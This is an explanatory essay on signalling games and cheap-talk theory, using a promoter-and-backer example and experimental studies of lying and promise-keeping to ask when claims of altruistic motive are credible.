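# Telling a sincere optimist from a selfish manipulator: signalling games and the credibility of altruistic claims

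## The two types, the observer and the signalling game

A signalling game is a model of a meeting between two people, one of whom knows something about himself that the other would like to know. The informed person speaks or acts first, and the other draws a conclusion from this and decides what to do. Michael Spence brought such models into economics in 1973 with the case of an employer who can see job applicants' education but not their ability. The models also fit the case of a person who says that his project will benefit everyone and that this is why he pursues it. Someone who means it has reason to say so, but so does someone who doesn't mean it but profits from being believed, and the listener must decide whether to trust the speaker.

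A promoter asks a backer to fund a project that he will run. He may be a sincere optimist, who wants others to benefit and believes his hopeful claims, whether or not they are true. Or he may be a selfish manipulator, who makes the same claims because being believed serves his own interest. The backer gains 10 if she trusts a sincere promoter, loses 20 if she trusts a manipulator, and gets 0 if she refuses. A sincere promoter gains 6 from her trust and a manipulator gains 9, and either gets 0 if she refuses. Before the meeting, she thinks the two types are equally likely. These figures are invented for illustration.

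They are enough to fix how sure the backer needs to be. Write p for the probability she gives to the promoter's being sincere. Trusting him then brings her, on average,

10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20,

which is at least 0 when p is two thirds or more. At even odds she expects to lose 5 by trusting, so she refuses. That is costly too, because half the promoters she turns away are sincere, and with each of them she forgoes 10 and he forgoes 6. If she could see motives directly she would trust the sincere half and refuse the rest, for an average gain of 5, and this is the most that any test of sincerity could be worth to her. The promoter's 6 and 9 do not enter her sum at all. They matter for what each type is prepared to do to win her over.

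### Two questions in the word "sincere"

People call a speaker sincere when he wants others to benefit, and also when he believes what he says. A speaker can meet both conditions, either one alone, or neither, which gives four combinations.

| | Believes the claims | Does not believe the claims |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants others to benefit** | The sincere optimist | A well-meaning exaggerator, who overstates the prospects because he thinks the cause deserves the money |
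| **Wants to gain for himself** | A selfish manipulator who happens to believe his own pitch | A selfish manipulator who thinks the pitch false or doubtful |

The manipulator fills the whole bottom row because he is defined by his selfish reason for speaking, whether or not he believes what he says. A salesman on commission, for example, may sincerely think the product is good.

What the backer needs to know about the promoter depends on what she is deciding. If she only wants a forecast, because she is choosing whether to build a shop next to the project, she should ask whether he believes what he says. She should also ask whether he knows enough to be reliable, since an honest optimist can be wrong. In this case the well-meaning exaggerator can mislead her, while a manipulator who believes his pitch may be useful. If instead she is handing over money that the promoter will control, she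 needs to know what he wants. The exaggerator is then the safer of the two, though she may be disappointed in the returns. If she is buying a finished product with a guarantee she can enforce, she hardly needs to ask about his beliefs or his motives.

In the running example, the promoter will control the money, so the two types differ in motive. The gain of 10 can be read as an average that includes sincere promoters whose hopes fail. The game leaves out the well-meaning exaggerator, and a backer who suspects she has met one would need a model with a third type.

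The word has even wider uses. In an essay on what he values in sincere people, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a man living among Nazis who hates Nazism and lies to his boss about his loyalty to Hitler. The man is insincere towards his boss but honest with himself, and Carlsmith mostly has this inner honesty in mind. He also describes someone who tells himself that he campaigns to save the whales for their sake, when he joined mostly for the status. Self-deception of this sort blurs the four combinations, which depend on a speaker knowing his own motive.

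### Why the motive matters when the act is the same

Two campaigners may hand out the same leaflets for years, one because she cares about whales and the other because she wants status. An observer who cares about whales could reasonably not mind which is which. Carlsmith grants much of this, writing that often the outcome is what counts and motives matter as clues to it. But motives also help predict what the leaflets do not show, which is how each campaigner will act once saving whales is no longer fashionable. On his account, people look for signs of good character because they want to know whom they can trust with what, and who will let the group down when no one is watching.

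In *Cooperate without looking*, Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) model this with the envelope game. In each round, the first player receives a sealed envelope containing the amount she would gain by cheating in that round. This amount is usually small but occasionally large. She chooses whether to open the envelope, then cooperates or cheats. The second player sees both choices and decides whether to continue the relationship.

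A partner who opens every envelope, and cooperates only when the temptation is low, can look faultless for a long time before a high temptation leads her to do serious harm. Hoffman and colleagues assume that this harm is large enough to make such a partner worse, on average, than no partner. For example, if the backer gains 10 from an honest round and loses 20 from a dishonest one, the partner is worth having only when the temptation is low in at least two thirds of rounds. If it is low in 60 per cent of rounds, the backer expects to lose 2 per round, even though most rounds go well.

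The second player would prefer a partner who does not weigh the temptation at all. Hoffman and colleagues prove that it can be stable for the first player to cooperate without looking at how large the temptation is, and for the second to leave if she ever looks. Let a be the first player's gain from a round of cooperation and w the chance that another round follows, so that the whole relationship is worth a/(1 − w) to her. Cooperation without looking can last if this value is at least as large as the average temptation. A partner who looks will stay honest only if it is at least as large as the highest temptation. When the value falls between the two, only a partner who does not look can be relied on. Their everyday example is a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper, whom people like better than one who first asks how long it is.

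This result only partly helps the backer. The second player in the envelope game can see whether the first has looked, but nobody can see a promoter privately weighing costs and benefits. It is also stable, whatever the payoffs, for the first player always to cheat and the second always to leave. Still, the model explains why a backer would pay attention to motive even if she cared only about results.

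Contract law offers a way to check this practical reason. Amegashie (2007), in *Intentions, Insincerity, and Prosocial Behavior*, cites Ayres and Klass's argument that people care whether a promise is sincere because damages for breach of contract do not fully compensate them. If a court would repay the backer's 20 in full and without trouble, her worst outcome would be 0, and she could trust anybody.

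Some people would still mind. Amegashie studies a person who receives an offer of help, or an invitation to dinner, and suspects that it comes from guilt. In his game she gains v by accepting a sincere offer, loses θ by accepting an insincere one and gets 0 by refusing. The backer's payoffs are a case of this. The loss θ may stand for time and effort wasted on a false friend or for the displeasure of being somebody's duty, and the algebra is the same for both. The senders differ, though, because Amegashie's insincere host hopes that she will decline, while the manipulator wants the backer to accept. Kartik and McAfee's *Signaling Character in Electoral Competition* treats voters in a similar way. Some of its candidates have "character", meaning that they hold to a platform regardless of the votes. A voter's satisfaction is a weighted average of the policy she gets and her opinion of the candidate's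 character, so she values character even when it doesn't change the policy.

An aversion to being used raises the probability of sincerity that the backer needs before she trusts someone. If being used adds a loss of 10, she loses 30 in all by trusting a manipulator, and the probability she needs rises from two thirds to three quarters.

In experiments, people respond to the motives behind identical acts. Orhun (2018), in *Perceived motives and reciprocity*, ran two experiments designed to separate the effect of perceived motives from the effects of outcomes and intentions. People reciprocated the same beneficial act less generously when the person who did it was more likely to have had a strategic reason. *Testing Theories of Fairness* similarly shows that people weighed both the final distribution of money and intentions when repaying one another. Models based on only one of these did not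 fit their behaviour.

*Relationship-Based Motives for Helping* (2025) reports four studies with 1,882 participants, in which people rated selfless motives for helping above motives that come from a relationship, and those above selfish ones such as building a reputation. *How Donor Motives Shape Third-Party Perceptions* (2026) compares hypothetical donors who make identical donations, some out of justice and some out of generosity. Both motives are altruistic, but people's views of the donors depended on whether the donors stated their motive themselves. These ratings do not show whether people value a good motive for its own sake or are predicting conduct out of habit. Either way, the backer has a reason to find out what the motive is.

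### The parts of the game

The promoter is the sender, the player who knows his own motives and speaks or acts first. The backer is the receiver, who observes what he says or does and responds. The sender's type is the private characteristic the receiver wants to know, here his motive. His message is what he says. Her prior belief is the probability she gives each type before the message, one half in the example. Her posterior belief is the probability she gives it afterwards.

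To predict how such a meeting goes, game theorists look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a set of plans for the players and beliefs for the receiver that meets two conditions. First, no player can do better by changing his or her plan, given those beliefs. Second, the beliefs fit the plans, because the receiver knows how each type behaves and infers correctly from what she sees.

The second condition doesn't restrict what the receiver believes after a message that no type ever sends, because there is no correct inference to draw from it. Suppose the backer starts out 80 per cent sure that the promoter is sincere, but would take any pitch as evidence of a manipulator. She would refuse anyone who pitched, so promoters may as well stay silent, and if they do, she never sees a pitch that could correct her belief. This is an equilibrium, even though trusting a promoter on her prior alone would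 bring her 4 on average. Game theorists regard many such equilibria as implausible and add further conditions to rule them out.

The equilibria differ in how much the receiver learns.

In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same signal. Here both promoters say that the project will benefit everyone, so the backer's belief that a promoter is sincere stays at one half, and she refuses. Neither promoter can do better by keeping quiet, because silence also gives him 0. If the prior were 80 per cent, the backer would instead trust everyone who made the pitch, and the manipulators would get their payoff of 9.

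In a separating equilibrium, different types send different signals, so the receiver learns the type. Suppose that sincere promoters let an auditor chosen by the backer inspect their books and manipulators do not, and that the backer trusts only those who do. For this to be an equilibrium, the sincere promoter must prefer being audited and trusted to being refused, given that trust brings him 6, and the manipulator must prefer being refused, even though trust would bring him 9. Whether any signal meets both conditions depends on how much each type would lose by sending it.

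In a babbling equilibrium, messages are unrelated to the truth and the receiver ignores them. For example, every promoter, whatever his motive, might toss a coin to decide whether to talk about public benefit or financial returns. The pitches vary, unlike under pooling, but the backer learns just as little from them, so she relies on her prior belief and refuses. Because the pitch doesn't affect her decision, no promoter has a reason to change his.

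### How much evidence the backer needs

Bayes' rule is the formula for moving from a prior belief to a posterior one. It is simplest in odds, that is, the probability that the promoter is sincere divided by the probability that he is not:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is from the sincere type than from the manipulator. The backer's threshold of two thirds equals odds of 2 to 1. She starts at 1 to 1, so she needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 2. A more suspicious backer, who starts at one chance in four (odds of 1 to 3), needs a ratio of at least 6. One who starts at 80 per cent (odds of 4 to 1) would keep trusting after mildly bad news, as long as the ratio was at least one half.

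How strongly an act supports sincerity depends on how much more often sincere promoters do it than manipulators do. Suppose 90 per cent of sincere promoters answer every question patiently, but 60 per cent of manipulators do too. The ratio is only 1.5, so after seeing a promoter do this, the observer's posterior is 60 per cent, and she would still lose 2 on average by trusting him. A rare act can be better evidence. If 2 per cent of sincere promoters do something that only 1 per cent of manipulators do, the ratio is 2, and seeing it brings her to her threshold.

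Several weak pieces of evidence can together be strong, because their likelihood ratios multiply. Two pieces with ratios of 1.5 give a combined ratio of 2.25, which is enough. This works only if the second piece gives the observer information that the first did not. Patience in the morning and patience in the afternoon probably count as one piece of evidence.

The rule also applies to the pitch itself. In Amegashie's game, the sincere type always makes the offer and the insincere type makes it with probability λ, so the likelihood ratio of an offer is 1/λ. If manipulators made the promoter's pitch no more than half the time, hearing it would be enough for the backer to trust the promoter. If they always make it, the ratio is 1 and she learns nothing from the pitch.

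A sender can deliberately produce two kinds of evidence. Cheap talk consists of messages that cost nothing to send, bind nobody and cannot be verified, such as the promoter's remark over lunch that he is in this for the good of the town. A costly signal is an observable act whose cost can differ between types, so it can carry information about the sender's type. For example, the promoter might put his own savings into the project or sign away his share of the profits.

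## Would both types say the same thing?

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, think the backer shouldn't ignore the promoter's remark over lunch just because he gives up nothing to make it. The remark can still matter to him because she may act on it. If a false remark would lead her to do something he dislikes, he has a reason to tell the truth.

Farrell and Rabin use two tests of whether a listener should believe cheap talk. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true. A stated intention is self-committing if the speaker has reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. The self-committing test applies only to plans, because a speaker's ability and sincerity are already fixed when they speak.

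### Two versions of a job interview

In Farrell and Rabin's example, a company called Rayco wants to hire Sally for one of two jobs. One is demanding and suits a person of high ability. The other is undemanding, and an able person would get bored and do it badly. Sally knows her own ability, while Rayco thinks high and low ability are equally likely. Each cell of the table gives Sally's payoff and then Rayco's. The two rows for low ability belong to different versions of the game.

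| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| **High ability** (both versions) | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Low ability**, if the demanding job would stress her | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| **Low ability**, if she wants the demanding job anyway | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

In the version where the demanding job would stress a low-ability Sally, a high-ability Sally gets 2 by saying her ability is high and 0 by hiding it. A low-ability Sally gets 1 by admitting her ability is low and 0 by claiming high ability. Both statements are self-signalling, so Rayco can believe what she says and put her in the right job without a diploma or any other costly signal.

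In the other version, the demanding job pays better and Rayco finds it hard to monitor performance, so a low-ability Sally wants it too. If Rayco believes her, she gets 2 by claiming high ability and 1 by telling the truth. Sally therefore makes the same claim whatever her ability, and Rayco learns nothing from it. Rayco still thinks high and low ability are equally likely, so it expects 0.5 from giving her the demanding job and 1.5 from the undemanding one, and it chooses the undemanding one. An able Sally gets 0, although she and Rayco would both gain if she could prove her ability.

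A babbling equilibrium exists even when Sally has no reason to lie, but Farrell and Rabin call it absurd for people who share a language. They think listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Rayco understands "my ability is high" in both versions, but has reason to doubt it only in the version where Sally has a reason to lie.

A speaker with no reason to lie may still prefer to say nothing. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If Rayco hires her for the right task, she gets 2 and Rayco gets 5. If it hires her for the wrong one, she gets 1 and Rayco gets −2. If it hires her as a manager who will choose the task herself, both get 3. If she tells Rayco which task is right, it will hire her for that task and she will get 2. If she doesn't tell, Rayco expects only 1.5 from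 guessing, so it will make her a manager. Farrell and Rabin therefore expect her to say "I won't tell you", even though there is an equilibrium in which she tells Rayco which task is right.

### Applying the test to the promoter's pitch

The claim "I am doing this for everyone" resembles Sally's claim of high ability when she wants the demanding job whether or not her ability is high. If the backer believes the claim and trusts the promoter, a sincere promoter gains 6 and a manipulator gains 9. Both types want the backer to believe it, so the claim is not self-signalling.

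Better wording would not help the backer tell the two types apart, because both would use it. Suppose that one pitch won the backer's trust 70 per cent of the time and another only 40 per cent. A sincere promoter would expect 4.2 from the first and 2.4 from the second, and a manipulator would expect 6.3 and 3.6. Since both would choose the first, every pitch that promoters use in equilibrium must be equally likely to win her trust.

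At even odds, that chance is zero. If every pitch won the backer's trust at least occasionally, she would have to be at least two thirds sure of the promoter's sincerity after each one, but only half of promoters are sincere.

*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) gives the general rule. If every type of sender ranks the receiver's possible actions in the same order, and no type is indifferent between them, then cheap talk cannot change what the receiver does. The size of the stakes makes no difference, because both types of promoter would want the backer's trust whether their gains were 600 and 9 or 6 and 900. Repeating the claim or making it with more passion doesn't help a sincere promoter either, as long as a manipulator can do the same without losing anything. The claim doesn't count against a promoter either, so the backer should judge him as she would have before hearing it.

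### Promises to cooperate

A promoter usually adds a promise about what he will do with the money. Farrell and Rabin test such promises on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by being selfish, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither is selfish than if both are. In their version, Susan and Roberto work on a joint project, and each chooses high or low effort. They get 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if neither does. If only one works hard, that person gets 5 and the other gets 8.

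Susan tells Roberto that she will work hard. If he believes her and works hard, she gets 7 by keeping her promise and 8 by breaking it, so the promise is not self-committing. It is not self-signalling either, because she gains 2 from his hard work whether or not she works hard too. Roberto therefore has no reason to believe her. Even if he believed her, he would do better by slacking.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, ran a prisoner's dilemma in Barcelona in which one player in each pair could send the other a written statement of intent. Senders announced that they would cooperate 79 per cent of the time, and kept their word in about 10 per cent of those cases. Only about 9 per cent of receivers cooperated after such an announcement.

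Whether the promoter's promise to spend the money on the town is self-committing depends on his type. A sincere promoter has reason to keep the promise because he wants the town to benefit, but a manipulator has none unless a contract or the hope of future dealings gives him one. Both types want the backer to believe the promise, so she still has to work out which type he is.

Real players may also care about more than the stated payoffs. Farrell and Rabin note that in experiments with moderate stakes, people often play the prisoner's dilemma as if they valued joint cooperation in itself. Suppose joint hard work were worth an extra 2 to Susan. If Roberto worked hard, she would then get 9 by keeping her promise and 8 by breaking it. The promise would be self-committing, but she would still want Roberto to believe it if she planned to slack.

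### The disagreement over the stag hunt

Game theorists disagree about promises that are self-committing but not self-signalling. The usual example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each choose whether to hunt stag or rabbits. They get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, she gets 0 and the rabbit hunter gets 8. Calliope should therefore hunt stag only if she is at least seven eighths sure that Artemis will too.

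Artemis says that she will hunt stag. If Calliope believes this and hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it, so the message is self-committing. But if Artemis secretly plans to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt stag, because this gives her 8 rather than 7. Aumann (1990), in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, concludes that Calliope learns nothing from the message about what Artemis will do, because Artemis would send it in either case. Farrell and Rabin accept the force of this argument, but they suspect that talking would still help a good deal in getting both to hunt stag.

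The disagreement depends partly on whether Artemis chooses her move before or after she sends her message. Charness quotes an earlier remark by Farrell that Aumann's criticism is compelling if she chooses her move first. If she sends her message first, she can take it into account when she chooses her move. She then does best by keeping her word if she expects Calliope to believe her, and Calliope can work this out.

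Charness tested both orders with one-way written messages. When senders wrote the message before choosing their move, pairs reached the efficient outcome, the equivalent of both hunting stag, 86 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent without messages. Senders who announced the efficient move made it 94 per cent of the time, often enough to justify believing them in all three versions of the payoffs that Charness used. When senders chose their move before writing the message, pairs reached the efficient outcome 38 per cent of the time. Only 57 per cent of those who announced the efficient move had chosen it, and a receiver in that version needed to be about 86 per cent sure that the sender had done so. Groups varied widely, however, with some settling on the efficient outcome and others on the safe one.

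An experiment in Manchester gave Aumann more support. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, had both players announce their intentions by computer at the same time and then choose. In a game with Aumann's payoff structure, players carried out 32 of their 130 agreements on the efficient outcome. In a similar game, a player who chose the safe option got the same payoff whatever the other player did, so had nothing to gain by misleading them. Players carried out 137 of 148 agreements in that game.

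The payoffs alone cannot explain why the results from Barcelona and Manchester differ. Charness ran the Manchester game with one-way written messages, and pairs reached the efficient outcome 84 per cent of the time. Two-way messages, computer screens or the participants' expectations of one another may explain the difference, and Charness leaves the question open. But the Barcelona results refute the claim that a message must be useless whenever the speaker wants the listener to believe it whether or not it is true.

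They reassure the backer less. The promoter has his motive before he speaks, so his case is more like the one where the sender has already moved. The payoffs also differ. Artemis does best when both hunters keep to the plan, so Calliope's trust gives Artemis a reason to be trustworthy. A manipulator gains his 9 at the backer's expense, and her trust gives him no reason to change.

### Claims about the size of the benefit

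The promoter may also say how large the benefit will be. This claim can carry some information, because a promoter with a poor project may not want the backer to treat it as an excellent one. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender and a receiver whose interests partly agree.

Suppose the backer now chooses how much to spend, rather than whether to trust the promoter. The true benefit is a number t between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and only the promoter knows it. The backer wants her spending to equal t. The promoter wants it to equal t + b, where the bias b is the extra spending he wants. Both of them know b. Each loses the square of the distance between the actual spending and his or her own ideal.

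*Deceived while Rational?* (Crawford, 2019) illustrates such a bias with a playful story about Henry Chichele, a fifteenth-century Archbishop of Canterbury, who asks King Henry VI to endow a college generously. Both men want the college to speed the souls of the dead out of purgatory, but only Chichele knows how large an endowment that requires. He also wants comfortable posts for his nephews, so he always wants the king to give a little more than the souls need.

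The backer cannot trust exact figures from a promoter with even a small bias. Suppose the bias b is 0.05 and the true benefit is 0.40. If the backer believed exact figures, the promoter would say 0.45. If she learned to subtract 0.05, he would say 0.50, and the more she subtracted, the more he would exaggerate. Farrell and Rabin point out that some talk can still be useful. If the backer listens only for "small", "medium" or "large", the promoter can exaggerate only by moving up a whole category, which may lead her to spend far more than he wants.

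Suppose instead that an honest optimist always overestimates the benefit by 0.05 and reports what he believes. Once the backer knows this, she can subtract 0.05 to get the true benefit, because he does not raise his figure to offset her discount.

The boundaries between the categories must be at points where the promoter doesn't mind which of the two neighbouring words he uses. Take a boundary with a category of length x below it and one of length y above it. The backer responds to each word by spending the average for its category, so she spends x/2 less than the boundary value or y/2 more. The promoter's ideal is b above the boundary. He is indifferent when the two amounts are equally far from his ideal:

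b + x/2 = y/2 − b, so y = x + 4b.

Each category must therefore be longer than the one below it by 4b, which is 0.2 when b is 0.05. Three categories have lengths x, x + 0.2 and x + 0.4, which add up to 1 if x is about 0.13. The boundaries are then near 0.13 and 0.47, and the backer spends about 0.07 when she hears "small", 0.30 when she hears "medium" and 0.73 when she hears "large". The promoter whose project is worth 0.40 wants her to spend 0.45. "Medium" gets him 0.15 less than this and "large" gets him 0.28 more, so he says "medium", which is true. A fourth category would not fit, because the four lengths would add up to more than 1.2.

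By the same rule, the promoter can convey less as the bias b grows. Even two categories require 4b to be less than 1, so the promoter cannot convey anything once b reaches 0.25. In the table, the backer's typical error is the square root of her average squared error.

| Bias b | Most categories possible | Boundaries | Backer's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
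| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.29 |

Large claims are the least precise. With a bias of 0.05, "small" covers 13 per cent of the range, while "large" covers 53 per cent and includes some projects slightly below average. With a bias of 0.20, a promoter can credibly admit that his project is in the worst tenth, but from any more hopeful claim the backer learns only that the project is not in that tenth.

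This vagueness hurts the promoter too. In this example, his average loss is always the backer's average loss plus b². If he could commit to reporting the exact truth, which cheap talk does not allow, only the b² would remain. With a bias of 0.05, his average loss would fall from about 0.018 to 0.0025.

Crawford and Sobel prove the result for a wider class of preferences. In every equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only which interval his information lies in, and the number of intervals has a maximum. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but gave a correct proof of the theorem.

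Equilibria with fewer intervals also exist, including babbling, which has only one. Sobel describes a condition for choosing among them, which is that a sender with the lowest possible value should not wish he could reveal it. With b = 0.05, a promoter whose project is worth nothing wants the backer to spend 0.05. With three intervals she spends 0.07, which he prefers to the nothing she would spend if she knew the truth. With two she spends 0.20, and he would rather she knew the truth. Under a further assumption that standard examples satisfy, only the equilibrium with the most intervals meets the condition.

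A promoter may be more credible when he compares projects. Sobel reports work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a sender who cannot credibly describe either of two values can credibly say which is larger. Suppose a promoter has two similar projects and wants extra money for both. He cannot exaggerate the rank of one without understating the rank of the other, so the backer has more reason to believe "the clinic will do more good than the park" than "both will do enormous good".

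None of this makes the promoter's claim to a good motive credible. The backer can interpret "medium" and "large" only if she knows the promoter's bias, but in the running example she does not know which type she faces. A sincere optimist may want slightly more spending than she does. A manipulator who wants as much money as possible, whatever the benefit, ranks her choices in the same order for every value of t, so he calls every project large. If she cannot tell the two apart, she does not know how much to discount "large".

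The results also assume that lying carries no penalty and that the receiver reasons correctly about who would say what. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge that people lie less and question one another less than the theory suggests. Crawford adds that equilibrium models cannot explain why deception so often succeeds. Before D-Day in 1944, the Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary to suggest that they would land at Calais. In equilibrium, the Germans would have ignored a message that an enemy could fake so easily. Instead, they put too much of their defence at Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy.

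## What lying costs the speaker

A promoter who lies may have to spend time falsifying accounts, risk a penalty if an auditor catches him, or feel guilty. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2008) adds losses like these to Crawford and Sobel's model of claims about the size of a benefit. In Kartik's version, the speaker loses more from a big lie than from a small one, and each further step from the truth adds a larger loss than the step before.

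### Why claims become inflated

Suppose again that the promoter wants the backer to spend 0.05 more than the true benefit t. Claiming a benefit of m now lowers his payoff by k(m − t)², where k measures how heavily lying counts against him and is set at 1 for now. As before, his payoff also falls by the square of the distance between her spending and his ideal.

The backer cannot simply believe his figure. If she did, a promoter whose project is worth 0.40 could gain by saying 0.41. The extra spending would raise his payoff by 0.0009, and the lie would lower it by only 0.0001. She therefore expects him to exaggerate. In equilibrium, almost every promoter overstates the benefit by about 0.05, and she subtracts 0.05 from what she hears. The promoter with the 0.40 project says 0.45, and she spends 0.40.

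When lying had no cost, he exaggerated more and more because she subtracted from what he said. Now he has a reason to stop at 0.45. If he said 0.46, he would gain 0.0009 from her extra spending, but his cost of lying would rise by 0.0011. If he said 0.44, he would save 0.0009 in lying costs but lose 0.0011 because she would spend less.

The exaggeration doesn't fool the backer, and the promoter would be better off if he could avoid it. But if he said 0.40, she would think his project was worth only 0.35. She will therefore undervalue the project of a sincere optimist who refuses to exaggerate.

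Promoters also cannot claim a benefit above 1. When k is 1, every promoter whose project is worth more than about 0.93 claims 1, so the backer cannot tell these projects apart. Kartik proves that some promoters with different projects must make the same top claim however costly lying is, at least in equilibria where a better project never leads to a lower claim. The table applies his model to a bias of 0.05. Its first row repeats the result when lying costs nothing.

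| Cost of lying, k | Usual exaggeration | Projects the backer cannot tell apart | Backer's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no fixed amount | all those in the same category | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | those above 0.88 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 0.05 | those above 0.93 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.025 | those above 0.96 | 0.002 |

Even a modest cost of lying makes claims far more informative if the backer knows the promoter's bias and his cost of lying. Kartik gives the example of a stock analyst whose bank has underwritten the shares he assesses. Such analysts tend to recommend the shares too warmly, but exaggerating costs them more when their pay depends more on accuracy.

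### A false claim about motive

The promoter either claims a good motive or doesn't. Suppose the cost of making this claim falsely varies among manipulators and is spread evenly between 0 and 15. Each manipulator knows his own cost, but the backer knows only the range. A sincere promoter has no cost of making the claim, so he always makes it. The backer therefore refuses anyone who doesn't make the claim.

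Let q be the probability that she trusts a promoter who makes the claim. A manipulator expects to gain 9q by lying, so he lies if his cost is below 9q. The share of manipulators who lie is therefore

9q/15 = 0.6q.

Call this share s. Sincere promoters and manipulators are equally common, so for every sincere promoter who makes the claim, s manipulators make it too. The probability that a promoter who makes it is sincere is

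1/(1 + s).

The backer is indifferent between trusting and refusing when this equals two thirds, which happens when s is one half. For half the manipulators to lie, 0.6q must equal 0.5, so q must be 5/6. We can picture this as five backers in six trusting the claim and the sixth refusing.

If every backer trusted the claim, the 60 per cent of manipulators whose cost of lying is below 9 would lie. Only 62.5 per cent of the promoters making the claim would then be sincere, and a backer would lose 1.25 on average by trusting one, so full trust would not last. If every backer refused, manipulators would gain nothing by lying, and only sincere promoters would make the claim. A backer could then gain 10 by trusting it, so full refusal would not last either.

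In equilibrium, the claim raises the backer's belief that the promoter is sincere from one half to two thirds, whereas it left that belief unchanged when lying carried no penalty. A sincere promoter's expected payoff rises from 0 to 5. The backer still gains nothing on average, because manipulators lie just often enough that her losses to them cancel her gains from sincere promoters.

Making lies a little costlier doesn't reduce the share of manipulators who lie. If the cost of lying ranged from 0 to 9, half the manipulators would lie and backers would trust the claim only half the time. As the top of the range rises towards 18, backers trust the claim more often, but half the manipulators still lie. Above 18, backers trust every claim and the share of manipulators who lie falls. With costs from 0 to 30, for example, 30 per cent of manipulators lie and a backer gains an average of 2 from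 each promoter she meets.

### How willing people are to lie

Gneezy (2005), in *Deception*, tested whether people weigh what a lie does to the other person. In his experiment, the sender knew how much two options would pay each player. The receiver knew none of the amounts and chose an option after reading the sender's message about which one would earn the receiver more. Gneezy varied how much the sender would gain and the receiver would lose if the receiver followed a false message.

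| Sender's gain from the lie | Receiver's loss | Senders who lied |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% |

Senders lied less when the lie did more harm and more when it paid better. But some of them may have told the truth out of generosity rather than a dislike of lying. To check this, Gneezy let other people choose between the same payments without having to lie. The shares who took the selfish option were 66, 42 and 90 per cent, all well above the shares of senders who lied.

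Hurkens and Kartik (2009), in *Would I Lie to You?*, could not rule out a simpler reading of these figures, in which people either never lie or lie whenever they prefer the result. On that reading, roughly half of the people in each version of the game were honest. If exactly half of all manipulators refused to lie however much they stood to gain, a backer who trusted every claim would be exactly at her threshold of two thirds.

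*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined data from 90 studies with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. In these studies, a participant might roll a die in private and report the result, earning more money for a higher report. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but researchers can compare a group's reports with what fair dice would produce.

In experiments that paid people according to what they reported, participants gave up, on average, about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. When the top payment was $1 and honest reports would have earned around 50 cents on average, participants typically took home 62 cents. This pattern held when researchers raised the payments 500-fold or had people report up to 50 times. In most of the studies the money came from the experimenter, but people behaved much the same in the few where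 it came from another participant.

Abeler and colleagues then ran experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why. In one, participants drew from an urn and earned more by reporting the better of two outcomes. When the share of better outcomes in the urn rose from 10 to 60 per cent, the share of people who lied rose by almost 30 percentage points. If people disliked only the lie, the urn's contents would not have mattered. A good report raises less suspicion when good draws are common, so people also seem to care about looking honest. In another experiment, a computer recorded the true draw, and people exaggerated significantly less. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest.

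This is a problem for the backer because most promoters say they want to benefit everyone, so a false claim of this kind hardly stands out and a manipulator risks little of his reputation by making it. More than half of the participants in the 90 studies were students, and manipulators who seek other people's money may mind lying much less than students do.

### Why people keep promises

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, studied promises that a player could break without detection. The first player could trust the second or take a safe payment of $5 each. If trusted, the second player could keep $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave the first player $12 five times out of six. A first player who got nothing could not tell bad luck from betrayal.

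When the second players could send a written message first, the share who chose to roll the die rose from 44 to 67 per cent, and the share of first players who trusted rose from 56 to 74 per cent. Charness and Dufwenberg attribute this to guilt. They argue that a promise raises the other person's expectations, and that people dislike letting down someone who expects a lot from them.

*Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) tested this explanation against a simpler one, that people dislike breaking their word. After the players had exchanged messages, Vanberg gave half of them new partners. Only the player about to decide learned of the change and could read what someone else had promised the new partner. The new partner therefore expected as much as the original one, but the person deciding had promised them nothing. Players cooperated more with a partner they had made a promise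 to than with one who had received the promise from someone else. This suggests that they cared about keeping their own word, not only about what the partner expected. For the backer, a promise that the promoter makes to her in person is therefore better evidence than the same promise in a brochure someone else wrote.

In *Cheap Talk Is Not Cheap*, Kirchsteiger, Legros and Aghadadashli (2021) report an experiment with 200 people in Düsseldorf that comes close to the backer's problem, because the players did not know each other's type. They randomly made each player either a "cooperator", who did best by choosing the helpful action if their partner did too, or a "defector", who always earned more by choosing the unhelpful one. Before choosing, each player could promise to be helpful. A defector who won a cooperator's trust earned 24 instead of 20, so both types had reason to make the promise.

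Nearly all the cooperators made the promise, but only about half the defectors did. Since the two types were equally likely, about two thirds of those who made it were cooperators. Cooperators earned 30.8 on average when promises were free and 21.7 when nobody could send a message. Under standard theory, which assumes that nobody minds lying, they could earn at most 30 in equilibrium.

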